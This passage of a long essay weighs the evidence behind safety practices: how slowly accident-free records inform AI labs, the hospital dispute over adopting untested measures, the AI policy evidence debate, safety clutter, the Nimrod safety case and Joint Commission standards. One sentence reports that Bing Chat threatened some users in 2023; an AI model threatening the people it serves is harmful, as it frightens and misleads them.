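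If the practice had halved the yearly risk to 0.5 per cent, the chance of a clean record would have been 0.995²⁴, or about 89 per cent. A clean record is only about 1.13 times as likely if the practice halves the risk as if it does nothing. Someone who first thought these two possibilities equally likely should raise their probability that the practice halves the risk from 50 per cent to 53 per cent. Even if the practice removed the risk completely, a clean record would be only 1.27 times as likely as if it did nothing.

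Evidence from accident-free years builds up slowly. Twelve labs would need about 38 years without an accident, or 457 lab-years, before their record was ten times as likely if the practice halves the risk as if it has no effect. Even if the practice does halve the risk, the labs have only about a 10 per cent chance of going that long without an accident.

The labs would learn a little more from an accident. Exactly one accident in 24 lab-years is about 1.8 times as likely if the practice is useless as it is if the practice halves the risk. But even if the practice halves the risk, the labs have an 11 per cent chance of at least one accident in that time, and they might then abandon it.

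It would be better to compare labs that use the practice with labs that do not. Researchers commonly design such a study to have a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference when there is none (the significance level) and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size (the power). For a yearly risk of 1 per cent in one group and 0.5 per cent in the other, the standard formula gives the number of lab-years needed in each group:

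(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995) / (0.01 − 0.005)² ≈ 4,700

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. With six labs in each group, the study would take nearly 800 years.

This calculation is fairly generous, because it assumes that all the labs in a group have the same risk, that the risk stays constant, that every serious accident becomes known, and that the groups differ only in the practice. It also assumes that accidents at different labs are independent, which is doubtful when the labs copy one another and use similar technology, because a weakness in one lab's system may well exist in the others. In the extreme case, either all twelve labs have an accident in a given year or none do. The 24 lab-years then contain only as much information as two years at a single lab, and a clean record favours the practice by a factor of only 1.01.

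Common harms can be studied with much smaller samples. If the risks were 10 per cent and 5 per cent, about 430 lab-years in each group would be enough. Hospital falls are even more common, which is why Shorr's trial of bed alarms was feasible.

For rare and serious accidents, though, the accident record cannot show whether a practice works soon enough to be useful. The claim that a practice halves the risk can be tested in principle, unlike some security claims that no observation could refute, but a lab would have to wait centuries for the result. Any earlier evidence has to come from near misses or intermediate measures.

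### What near misses and intermediate measures can add

A near miss is an event that could have led to an accident but did not. Near misses are usually more common than accidents, so a study that counts them can be much smaller. If each lab had ten near misses a year and the practice halved them, about five lab-years in each group would be enough to detect the effect, on similar assumptions. Twelve labs could finish the study within a year.

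It is hard to infer from near misses whether the practice prevents accidents. It might prevent minor slips without addressing the causes of disasters. It might also change how many near misses staff report. If a lab punishes people for mistakes, its count could halve without the lab becoming any safer. Encouraging reporting could raise the count even as safety improves.

Intermediate measures have a similar weakness, and copying can make it worse. In *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, Louis and Dubova (2026) ran 2,301 simulations of scientists who experiment on an artificial world, build theories of it and borrow parts of one another's theories. These scientists could judge a theory only by how well it fitted the data they had collected. Because Louis and Dubova had built the world, they could also check how well each theory described the rest of it.

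The simulated scientists consistently overrated their theories, and a stronger preference for copying theories that looked successful widened the gap between apparent and real performance. They eliminated poor theories efficiently but explored a narrower range of theories and failed to find better ones. When they adjusted their copying to make their theories look as successful as possible, the theories' real performance got worse.

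The result concerns simulated scientists and their theories, so it may not carry over to labs and their safety measures. But labs that all copy the measure with the best score on a shared benchmark could easily make the same mistake. If the benchmark leaves out the situations in which the measure fails, the labs will converge on it and grow more confident in it.

### Learning from how a measure works

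One objection is that organisations also learn by asking how a measure works, not only by counting accidents and copying successful organisations. An engineer who understands why a relief valve stops a boiler from exploding can test the valve without waiting for an explosion. Similarly, a lab can test its protections against model theft by hiring people to try to steal its models.

This objection is good when only a few steps link the measure to the harm and someone can test each one. It is weaker when the steps depend on how people behave. Bed alarms had a sensible mechanism, but testing the pads would not have shown how nurses would respond to the alarms.

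Organisations also notice when other adopters are disappointed. Greve (2011) studied the spread of an innovation that was worth less than firms had expected. Firms imitated one another's decisions to adopt it, but became less likely to adopt once earlier adopters had started using it or had abandoned it. So bad news can slow a fad, at least when users can tell that the innovation has disappointed them. A lab that had no serious accidents before or after adopting a measure has no such disappointment to report.

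Organisations may learn less than people assume, even from visible failures. Researchers have often looked for learning by relating an organisation's performance to its cumulative count of past failures. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* uses simulations to argue for caution about the associations they found, and instead examines the few operations that follow a success or a failure. This method found little evidence that liver transplant surgeons learn from failure, though they may learn too slowly for the next few operations to show it. A failed transplant is also very hard to overlook, whereas a near miss at an AI lab may go unnoticed or unreported.

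## The dispute over sharing practices before they are proven

Accident records can take centuries to show whether a measure prevents rare disasters, so publishers of safety lists often have to decide whether to include measures that sound sensible but have never been adequately tested. Patient safety researchers in the United States argued about this in two articles that the medical journal JAMA published together in July 2002. Leape, Berwick and Bates (2002), in *What Practices Will Most Improve Safety?*, wanted hospitals to adopt promising measures without waiting for trials. Shojania, Duncan and McDonald (2002), in *Safe but sound*, wanted safety measures to meet the standard of evidence used for medical treatments.

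### The list behind the exchange

In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, publicised estimates that medical mistakes injured more than a million Americans a year and killed nearly 100,000. It recommended that the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) find out which safety practices work and send a list of best practices to all clinicians. AHRQ asked the National Quality Forum, a standards body, to have a panel of experts agree on a list. It also gave a team from Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco six months to review the evidence.

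AHRQ's *Making Health Care Safer* (2001) identified 83 safety practices. It defined a safety practice as something that makes harm from care less likely, so a measure that reduced errors but not harm did not qualify. AHRQ counted 70 systematic reviews and 293 other studies as evidence for the practices, and people ordered or downloaded more than 500,000 copies of the report.

The review rated the evidence highly for measures against infections, blood clots and surgical complications. It gave much lower ratings to information technology and ideas from aviation and other dangerous industries, and some leaders of the field objected. Leape and colleagues called the review "superb and groundbreaking", but they did not want hospitals to neglect a measure just because few trials supported it.

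Shojania and Thomas later gave a fairly conciliatory account of the exchange in *Trends in adverse events over time* (2013), describing it as mainly a disagreement about priorities. Hospitals could start with measures that had good evidence of preventing one complication, or with broader changes that had less evidence but might prevent many kinds of harm. People could disagree about which to put first without disagreeing about what counts as evidence. The argument about evidence itself reached its height in 2007, when Auerbach, Landefeld and Shojania criticised the rapid spread of untested measures in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Berwick answered them a year later.

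### The case for sharing early

The argument for early sharing has roughly these steps:

1. Patients are suffering preventable harm now.
2. A measure that rests on sound reasoning, or has worked in another industry, will probably help.
3. A useless measure costs little, and hospitals can drop it later.
4. Good trials take years, and some measures can't have one.
5. So waiting for proof costs more lives than it saves.

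Everyone in the dispute accepted the first step. The other side denies the second and third, and accepts only part of the fourth.

A good argument for this side is that ranking practices by evidence favours those that are easy to study. Researchers can test an antibiotic-coated catheter by counting infections with and without it, but training a surgical team to work together better is much harder to test. Shojania and the other reviewers acknowledged that clinical studies were more numerous and more rigorous than studies of teamwork training or safety culture. A chapter of their report, *Drawing on Safety Practices from Outside Healthcare*, anticipated that readers would wonder why there were so few practices from other industries, and the report called for more research on them. The reviewers regarded many of these practices as untested, not ineffective, but a hospital manager could easily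 read a low rating as advice not to adopt the practice.

*The Science of Improvement* (Berwick, 2008) argued that randomised trials are often the wrong tool. Its main example is the rapid response team, a group of expert clinicians who come to the bedside when a patient is getting worse, before the heart stops. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, where Berwick worked, had been promoting these teams, and local experience often suggested that they reduced cardiac arrests. But in 2005 a large trial, MERIT, reported no benefit.

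Berwick replied that MERIT was inconclusive. Its designers expected 30 outcome events per 1,000 admissions, but fewer than 7 occurred, so the trial was far too small. Some hospitals in the comparison group introduced rapid response anyway, while several that were supposed to introduce it did not. He also thought that such trials reveal little about why a team succeeds in one hospital and fails in another, since that depends on leadership, local history and many details of how staff set it up.

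This criticism of the trial is fair, but it means the teams remain untested. The favourable local reports compare results before and after the teams were introduced, so other changes over the same period could explain the improvements. Hospitals where the teams achieved nothing may also have been less likely to report their results.

Berwick's point about thresholds seems stronger. The conventional test for statistical significance makes it hard to conclude that a change works when it does not. That caution is sensible if change is risky and current care is good, but it makes less sense if current care injures a million people a year.

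### The case for testing first

The opposing argument also begins with patients who need help, but it makes different assumptions about the measures:

1. Plausible measures often fail, or work only in some places.
2. Every measure uses staff, time and money, and some cause new harm.
3. Hospitals that adopt a measure without a plan to evaluate it will not find out that it failed, so they will keep it.
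4. Some kind of fair test is usually possible.
5. So nobody should recommend a measure widely before it has passed one.

Supporters of early sharing can accept the first two steps, at least for some measures. They have to deny the third, because their case relies on hospitals learning as they go. Berwick also denies the fourth if a fair test must be a randomised trial.

Auerbach and the other critics did not think urgency justified recommending practices before they were proven. As UCSF's *Evidence of results is key to improving healthcare* (2007) reports, they pointed out that cancer, AIDS and heart disease are urgent too, and treatments for them still need evidence before they are recommended. They also considered the objection that some measures are too obviously good to need a test, with hand washing as the usual example. Hospitals had tried many ways to get staff to wash their hands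 more, without establishing that staff did so. It may be obvious that clean hands prevent infections, but it is not obvious that the posters or training sessions a hospital would find on a list of recommended practices get staff to wash their hands.

Some evidence supports the claim that plausible measures often fail. In its follow-up to the 2001 report, AHRQ noted that some safety practices had unintended consequences and that others worked in research settings but failed when more hospitals adopted them. Shojania and Thomas wrote in 2013 that medicine still had few effective safety interventions. Berwick's own article opens with radical mastectomy, an operation for breast cancer that surgeons performed for more than 80 years until trials found it no better than simpler treatment. This evidence does not establish a success rate, though, because researchers do not choose at random which measures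 to test.

Useless measures vary greatly in how much money and time they waste. A warning label costs almost nothing, whereas a new computer system can occupy a hospital's staff for years and keep them from other work. A useless measure can also draw attention away from the real cause of a problem. *Burnout and patient safety*, a research review, warns that acting on mixed evidence can make individual staff responsible for problems that come from how the organisation runs.

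Both sides want hospitals to evaluate the safety practices they adopt. Auerbach and colleagues accepted that a randomised trial is sometimes impossible, but said that other evaluations can still give robust answers. Berwick called the choice between urgency and evidence a false one, and wanted hospitals to make small changes quickly, study the results and adjust. The two sides disagree about how good the evaluation has to be and how many hospitals should use a practice while it is being evaluated.

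A lack of money also limits testing. Shojania and Thomas put the budget of the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, at about 60 times AHRQ's. A measure may go untested for decades because nobody pays for the study.

MERIT also shows how sharing a practice early can make it harder to test. Some comparison hospitals introduced rapid response anyway, which made the trial less informative. If a measure spreads as widely as bed alarms have, it may no longer be possible to test it.

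### Adopting now or testing first: a calculation

A simple expected-value calculation shows which of these disagreements matter most. It multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The numbers here are invented.

Suppose a group of hospitals is considering a new measure and plans ten years ahead. The chance that the measure works is p. If it works, it prevents 10 serious injuries a year. Whether or not it works, it takes up staff and money that would otherwise prevent 2 injuries a year. A trial would take three years and always give the right answer. Without a trial, the hospitals never notice that a useless measure is useless, and keep it for the full ten years. Ignoring the cost of the trial, the expected numbers of injuries prevented are:

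adopt now = p × 10 × (10 − 2) − (1 − p) × 10 × 2

test first = p × 7 × (10 − 2)

If p is 50 per cent, adopting now prevents 30 injuries and testing first prevents 28. If p is 30 per cent, adopting now prevents 10 and testing first prevents about 17. The two options prevent the same number of injuries when p is about 45 per cent.

More generally, adopting now is better when

p × years of waiting × yearly net benefit > (1 − p) × years a useless measure stays × yearly cost

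The left side is what patients lose by waiting for a good measure, and the right side is what they lose by keeping a bad one. Changing one number at a time moves the break-even point a long way:

| Change to the example | Adopting now is better if p is above |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Hospitals drop a useless measure after 2 years | 14% |
| The trial takes 1 year | 71% |
| The measure costs 0.5 injuries a year | 15% |
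| The measure costs 5 injuries a year | 77% |

Two people who agree that 30 per cent of plausible measures work can still disagree about whether to share measures before they are proven, because one expects hospitals to drop the ones that don't work after two years and the other expects hospitals to keep them for ten.

However, quick withdrawal depends on good evaluation, because hospitals can drop a useless measure after two years only if they can tell by then that it is useless. Berwick's position therefore depends heavily on whether small local studies can detect failure. They might if the harm is common, but they probably can't if it is rare, and hospitals would then be back to keeping the measure for ten years.

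A third option is for half of the hospitals, chosen at random, to adopt the measure now while the rest wait for the result. With p at 50 per cent, this prevents a net 4.5 injuries in the first three years and 28 in the next seven. The total of 32.5 is higher than for either of the original options. Testing Treatments' *Providing treatment as part of a fair test* similarly recommends that doctors offer treatments with uncertain effects only as part of a formal evaluation. But the rules can discourage such evaluations. The same text quotes a British paediatrician's complaint about needing permission to give a treatment to half the patients in order to study it, but not to give it to all of them.

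The calculation changes if no trial can finish within the ten years, as with measures against serious accidents at AI labs. "Test first" then means "never adopt", which prevents no injuries, so adopting now is better whenever p is above 20 per cent. If the measure causes 5 injuries a year, p has to be above 50 per cent. For rare disasters, a measure that does little harm may be worth adopting on fairly weak grounds, but a more harmful one needs a much better argument.

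### The same dispute over AI policy

AI researchers have had a similar dispute, mostly about laws. In September 2024, during the debate over SB 1047, a California bill on the most advanced AI models, seventeen researchers published a joint statement, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence for the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They feared that major laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good. They did not define "highly committal", so it was unclear which laws would have to meet that standard.

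Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied the following February. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The existing evidence leaves out many AI risks.
2. Companies hold much of the missing evidence and have reasons not to produce or publish it.
3. Rules that require them to document and report would bring it out at little cost.
4. So a lack of evidence is a reason to pass such rules now.

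Supporters of sharing practices before they are proven argue that some harms are hard to measure and others have not happened yet. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that record contributed to engineers' neglect of warnings. Supporters also cite Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some of its users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. Supporters also quote legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, because the documents may turn up in court.

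The third step depends on the distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Casper and colleagues propose 15 objectives that they class as process regulation, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protections.

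Bommasani and colleagues had already asked for more transparency and suggested that a registry might help. But they wanted further study of which models such rules should cover, and saw no solid evidence for the thresholds in current policies, which are based on the computing power used to train a model. Casper and colleagues agree that computing power is a poor guide to risk, but would still use it for process rules, since at worst some companies would do unnecessary paperwork. In the terms of the calculation, they think the yearly cost is close to zero, so there is little reason to wait. That is plausible for registration but less obvious for a full risk assessment, which takes time from people who could be doing other safety work.

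In July 2025 all seventeen signatories and three new co-authors published a revised statement that narrowed the gap considerably. They acknowledged that people have used calls for evidence to justify inaction, as the tobacco industry did, and said that policymakers should not remain idle while the evidence is thin. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, protect outside researchers who look for flaws, and require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices. The new version omits the demand for a high evidentiary standard before highly committal policy.

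Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate, though not decisive, reason to postpone substantive regulation. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether risk assessments should be compulsory and how far to trust the existing evidence. They would make the assessments compulsory, while the revised statement refers to incentives. They are also more suspicious of the evidence, because so much of it comes from the industry or industry-funded researchers. They criticised the 2024 statement for not disclosing that five of its authors had ties to companies that regulation might affect, and the 2025 version lists such ties. Those ties are a good reason to check the argument carefully, but they do not show that it is wrong.

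### Evidence of a risk and evidence for a measure

The hospital and AI disputes are about different kinds of evidence. In 2002 both sides accepted that hospitals were injuring patients, and the question was whether particular measures would reduce the injuries. The argument in AI policy has mostly been about whether the risks are real and how large they are. The high standard in the 2024 statement applied to evidence of the risks, although the statement also called for research on how to reduce them.

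Evidence of a risk is easily mistaken for evidence that a protection works. Transformer, a publication about AI, noted that the 2024 statement's proposal for a "blueprint" matching possible developments to policy responses closely resembles the "if-then commitments" that some AI safety researchers promote. Under such a commitment, if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain protections in place. Companies can test for the capability to get evidence of the risk, but the commitment also depends on the assumption that the protections work. If they don't, a company could measure the capability perfectly and apply the protections on schedule without becoming any safer.

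In the calculation, stronger evidence of a risk raises the number of injuries that a working measure would prevent, but it does not raise p, the chance that the measure works. A larger risk may justify adopting a measure that is less likely to work, but it also makes it more important to find out whether the measure works, since people who rely on a useless one have more to lose.

Some measures are worth adopting even if the risk from AI turns out to be small. The revised statement recommends making ordinary software more secure, because its defences are already inadequate against human attackers. Researchers can look for evidence on such a measure without first settling how dangerous AI will become.

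Casper and colleagues' proposals are also largely untested. They defend the proposals as ways to produce evidence, a claim that is easier to check than whether the proposals prevent disasters. After a few years, a regulator could see whether the reports contained useful information it did not already have.

Two of the 15 objectives are riskier from the point of view of a practice repository. One would have government institutes curate best practices and encourage developers to follow them, which would create another list with the same problem of deciding what goes on it. The other would let courts compare a company's safety documents with those of its peers, so that companies compete to follow established best practices. This could expose a company that has done much less than its peers, but it would also add to the legal risk, described in Edelman's research, of dropping an established practice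 that does not work.

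## The view that safety rituals have uses of their own, and the costs they carry

Both sides in the dispute over early sharing judged a practice by whether it prevents harm. Some safety researchers think this test leaves out much of what safety practices do. A practice that prevents no accidents may still persuade a client to hire a firm, or remind managers that they are supposed to care about workers.

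### Safety work and the safety of work

*Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) distinguishes the two terms in its title. Safety work is whatever an organisation does mainly to manage safety, such as risk assessments, audits and training for new staff. The safety of work is the prevention of injury.

*Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?* (Provan and Rae, 2020), a talk to Australian workplace inspectors, said that the safety of work depends on the surroundings, the people nearby, the tools and how someone does the task. Most safety work affects these only indirectly. A training session makes work safer only if it changes what a new worker knows, that knowledge changes what the worker does, and the new behaviour is safer. People can reasonably disagree about how often all three happen.

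Rae and Provan divide safety work into four kinds. *Smoke Screen Safety*, a blog post critical of their paper, quotes the definitions.

- Social safety work affirms that people value safety. An example is the "safety moment", when someone opens a meeting with a remark or a story about safety.
- Demonstrated safety work proves safety to outsiders. A contractor writes a method statement, which describes how a crew will do a risky job, because the client or an inspector will ask for it.
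- Administrative safety work sets rules and keeps the system running. Someone has to update the register of risks and compile the injury statistics.
- Physical safety work changes the workplace, for instance by putting a guard rail around a roof.

One safety activity can fall into several categories. In a "Take 5", a worker pauses before a task to look for hazards and fills in a card. The pause may help the worker, but Rae says people write the result down so they can show it to someone later.

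The blog post's objection that safety is none of these four things, but is really about helping people to tackle risk, seems to miss the point. Rae and Provan are classifying what organisations do in the name of safety, and they agree that much of it may have little to do with preventing injuries. They describe safety work as primarily a performance. The safety of work is so hard to measure that evidence of safety work takes its place. But they think organisations may need the performance. A company that did no safety work could not convince outsiders that it was doing enough, and might then be unable to operate.

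### What the rituals achieve

Outsiders have to decide whom to trust, but they can rarely watch the work. Rae gives the example of roadside crews who maintain water systems. Even people from the same company have to phone the supervisor to find out where a crew is, so the crew knows they are coming. An inspector in that position has little to go on except documents. Trusting a firm because of its documents is reasonable if firms with good paperwork are also careful on site. They may be, because a chaotic firm would struggle to produce good paperwork, but Rae acknowledges that there is very little specific evidence linking safety work to the safety of work.

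The argument so far is close to Meyer and Rowan's account of legitimacy, but Rae adds that some rituals are for the people inside the organisation. He says he has never met anyone who seriously believes that a safety moment makes people safer. He thinks managers hold them because they spend the rest of the meeting trading safety against other goals and want at least five minutes in which safety comes first.

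Administrative work helps people coordinate. When several contractors share a building site, a common permit system can stop one crew from switching on the power while another is working on the cables. Workers can also learn from a written rule how much risk their employer will accept, and if they are under pressure to carry on, they can point to the rule as a reason to stop. If that happens often, the rule prevents injuries in a way that nobody thought to measure.

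Rituals can also give safety staff some standing. Safety staff usually advise managers rather than give them orders, so a required report or a regular item at a meeting gives them a chance to be heard. But the evidence on whether this leads to influence is discouraging. Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, found that safety professionals concentrated on social, demonstrated and administrative work and had difficulty getting physical changes made. Managers put their own objectives ahead of the safety professionals' advice, and the safety professionals often could not say what a task was for.

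### When the ceremony becomes real

A symbolic programme may also become a real one. Haack and Schoeneborn suggested that an organisation's practice can catch up with its promises, and the sociologist András Tilcsik described how this happened in a government agency in a post-communist country. His *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) follows the agency over several years, drawing on staff accounts and the agency's own records.

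The agency had officially adopted a system for dividing its money using data and formulas, but its established officials objected and kept using their own judgement. Even to pretend to follow the system, the agency needed people who could do the calculations, so it brought them in. The newcomers believed in the system, and as they gained numbers and influence, the real budgets began to follow the formulas.

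The same could easily happen with safety. A company that appoints a head of safety to please a client may find that this person expects to be listened to. This would also fit Kalev and colleagues' finding that diversity programmes did best where an employer had made someone responsible for them.

Tilcsik's case shows that officials began to follow a policy, but not that the policy was good. Ramoglou and colleagues studied a counter-example, a development charity whose Asian office took a largely symbolic count of beneficiaries seriously and served its mission worse. One agency and one charity cannot show which outcome is more common. But a publisher of safety measures should not assume that listing a symbolic one is harmless, because someone may carry it out in earnest.

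### Safety clutter

Provan once found a 26-page method statement for spraying weeds with a non-toxic product from a hardware shop. Documents like this are safety clutter, a term Rae and several colleagues introduced in 2018 for procedures, documents, roles and activities that exist in the name of safety but add nothing to the safety of the work.

*Safety clutter* (Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, 2026) summarises the three ways Rae's group thought clutter arises. Duplication means doing several things that serve the same purpose. Generalisation means applying a rule where it does not belong, as when office staff have to follow procedures written for dangerous field work. Over-specification means turning a simple precaution into a long procedure.

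Two safety activities that perform the same function can both be useful, because each can fail. If two inspectors each miss 10 per cent of faults, and do so independently, together they miss only 1 per cent. Rae therefore goes too far when he says on The Safety of Work podcast, which he presents with Provan, that at least one of two such activities must be unnecessary. The second inspection is clutter, though, if it misses the same faults as the first, or if each inspector takes less care because the other will look too.

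Clutter accumulates because adding a safety task is easier than removing one. After an accident, managers need to show that they have responded, and a new form is a quick way to do it. Few events prompt them to remove one. No one gets blamed for keeping a form, but a manager who abolishes one may be blamed for the next accident. Edelman's work on the courts suggests that companies may face a similar risk.

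Lim, Lingard and colleagues (2025), in *Decluttering Safety*, interviewed 18 people from contractors, clients, regulators, unions and other bodies in Australian construction. A union representative complained of 32-page method statements. An employers' representative said that because nobody read method statements of 60 to 90 pages, companies had added a Take 5 card that covered the same hazards. One contractor dealt with four or five outside auditors a year, each with different ideas about what its safety system should contain. Another interviewee described a company that installed live tracking in its vehicles but still made staff fill in the old journey form.

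Raheemy and colleagues held focus groups with 29 construction safety professionals and spent about 200 hours observing 11 building sites. They concluded that clutter usually depends on how people carry out an activity, so the same briefing can be useful at one company and a waste of time at another. They call this conditional clutter. Pure clutter, by contrast, has little value however well people do it. One example is treating the total rate of recorded injuries as a reliable guide to the risk of serious ones. According to AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds*, one participant spent more than 90 minutes every morning on overlapping forms before work could start, and one crew heard the same hazard information in three meetings in one day. A superintendent complained that "they just add stuff without actually seeing if it works or not".

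These are good descriptions of wasted time, but they rest largely on the opinions of people who dislike the paperwork. Contractors, who would presumably be glad to have less of it, helped to fund the Australian study. A worker can more easily tell that a form takes half an hour than whether it prevents one death in ten thousand jobs. Raheemy and colleagues say that more evidence is needed to establish a causal link between clutter and serious injuries. Lim and colleagues point out that the effects of removing supposed clutter are also untested, so an organisation could remove something that was protecting people. "Clutter" therefore often means an untested practice that staff have lost faith in, perhaps rightly.

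### False assurance and the Nimrod safety case

False assurance is a more serious harm than wasted time: people assume a hazard is under control because the document about it is complete. The best-documented example is the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the wider causes in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

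Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel, most likely from an overflow during refuelling, had reached a very hot air duct low in the fuselage. The danger came from design decisions made in about 1969, 1979 and 1989. In 2002, new regulations required military aircraft to have a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Some AI companies now write safety cases too. The Nimrod's took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

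The executive summary of the review, which a training company reprints in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, explains how the fatal hazard got through:

1. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, examined the aircraft's hazards but left 40 per cent of them "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". The fire risk from the duct, hazard H73, was one of those left both open and unclassified.
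2. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE's representatives gave the impression that they had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how much remained.
3. The Ministry of Defence's project team did not read the reports carefully, and signed the work off.
4. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, also signed it off, without having read any of the reports.
5. The project team later dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable".

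Each signature made the next one easier to give. The people involved also widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, a mistake that is easy to make when the accident record is clean.

The safety case gave false comfort mostly to people in offices. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that very few people at RAF Kinloss, where the aircraft were based, knew that the safety case existed. Those who didn't can hardly have relied on it, and they had no chance to correct it, although they knew better than anyone how the aircraft were flown and maintained.

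It is less clear how much harm the document did compared with having no safety case. Haddon-Cave found that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. But the hazard had existed for decades before the new rules required a safety case, and without them it might well have stayed unnoticed. A bad safety case can, however, weaken the response to other warnings. In November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call". An official who believed that experts were already dealing with the aircraft's hazards would have had less reason to worry about the rupture.

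Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He wanted the armed services to write short ones themselves, with front-line staff playing a major part, and to rename them "Risk Cases" so that writers would look for dangers instead of assuming safety. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already heard similar complaints that railway companies relied on consultants to write their safety cases, and that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

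The new name does not seem to have stuck. *MASSC Issue 3*, a British defence manual, still refers to an "Air System Safety Case", though it has a chapter on pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who study safety cases, say there is little empirical evidence of their benefits. Haddon-Cave's remedy is sensible, but whether it prevents harm is largely untested.

### What would decide a particular case

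Whether a ritual is worth keeping depends mainly on what it displaces and whether anyone relies on it as proof of safety. A safety moment at the start of a meeting takes only five minutes, and nobody would treat it as evidence that an aircraft is safe. Ninety minutes of forms every morning is harder to justify, at least if the supervisor would otherwise be out on the site.

Even a useful practice can do harm if people rely on it and become less careful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers' own inspections find 60 of every 100 serious hazards, and that a new paper review finds a fifth of those they miss. If the engineers inspect as carefully as before, the total rises to 68. If they trust the review and relax, so that they find only 45, the review adds 11 and the total falls to 56. The total falls below the original 60 whenever the engineers find fewer than 50 on their own. A review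 that found nothing would do less harm if everyone knew it was for show and kept inspecting as before, because the total would stay at 60.

This causes a problem for part of Rae and Provan's defence. Social rituals can keep people's attention on safety, and administrative ones can coordinate people, without anyone treating the ritual as proof of safety. But demonstrated safety work earns trust because outsiders do treat it as proof. That trust is useful if safer firms produce better documents. Otherwise, the client or inspector is in much the same position as the officials who signed off the Nimrod. The workers may know that a method statement is for show, but the inspector may not. So demonstrated safety work needs evidence that it reflects how safe a firm is, even if the other kinds can sometimes do without such evidence.

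An organisation can learn a good deal about both points itself. It can record what supervisors stop doing when a new form arrives, and ask the people who receive the form which of their decisions, if any, it has changed. It can also plant a few known errors in a document, with suitable safeguards, and see whether anyone who signs it notices. Where the harm is common enough to count, it can withdraw the practice from randomly chosen sites, as Pu and colleagues did with bed alarms.

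## Do recommended hospital safety practices work when tested?

Medicine has run more trials of its safety measures than most other fields, so its results are some of the best evidence on how often plausible measures fail. Even so, hospitals must follow many rules that nobody has tested in a trial.

### What the Joint Commission cites for its rules

When the Joint Commission introduces new standards for American hospitals, it publishes reports that give the requirements, rationale and references. In a 2022 BMJ study, Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether the references supported the standards. They examined four reports on standards due to take effect between July 2018 and July 2019. The reports contained 20 standards that hospitals could act on, made up of 76 requirements, and cited 48 references, which two researchers read in full.

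The references fully supported six of the standards, partly supported six and did not support the other eight. Five of the six fully supported standards still relied on weak evidence, from levels 4 and 5 of a scale where level 1 is the best and level 5 the worst. Those levels include expert opinion and reports on a series of patients with no comparison group. Only the sixth standard cited anything from the top two levels. The researchers also graded how strongly the evidence justified each recommendation, and gave the other five a D. Clay Smith explains in an editor's note to Leonard's summary of the study that a D means the evidence is of very low quality and any estimate of the effect is very uncertain.

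The study covers only one year's standards and only the references that the Joint Commission chose to cite, so a standard may have good evidence behind it that the Commission left out. The two researchers also had to use their judgement. Their agreement score was 0.73, where 1 is perfect, so another pair might have classified a few standards differently. According to Northwestern University's *Hospitals bound to patient safety rules that aren’t all backed by evidence*, the team suspects that many older standards are no better supported. The study didn't test this, and the older standards may cover basic precautions that researchers have studied more.

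The reports show no tests of the eight unsupported standards, but the standards may still work. They also add to the cost of complying with accreditation, which Leonard puts at up to 1.7 per cent of a facility's annual operating costs.

### A list that graded its evidence

AHRQ's 2001 review of safety practices, which led to the exchange in JAMA, included ratings of the evidence. These are in *Addendum to Summary*, which sorts 73 practices into five groups by likely impact and strength of evidence. The top group has 11 practices, including antibiotics to prevent wound infections and drugs called beta-blockers to protect the heart during surgery. Bed alarms are in the middle group. The bottom group also has 11 practices, including counting sponges so that none are left inside the patient and marking the part of the body to be operated on.

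A low rating could mean that a practice had few studies behind it, or that good studies had found almost no effect. The reviewers therefore ranked research priorities separately, so that a promising but unstudied practice would come high on that second list. But the press release announcing the review (AHRQ, 2001) described all 73 practices as likely to improve patient safety, which must have made the lowest-rated practices look better than their ratings justified.

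### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization (WHO) issued its 19-item Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. The surgical team completes part of it before the anaesthetic, part before the first cut and the rest before the patient leaves the operating room. Staff confirm the patient's identity and the operation, introduce themselves by name and role, and check that the patient has had any antibiotics they need. At the end they account for the instruments and sponges. The checklist combines items from the top and bottom of AHRQ's ratings.

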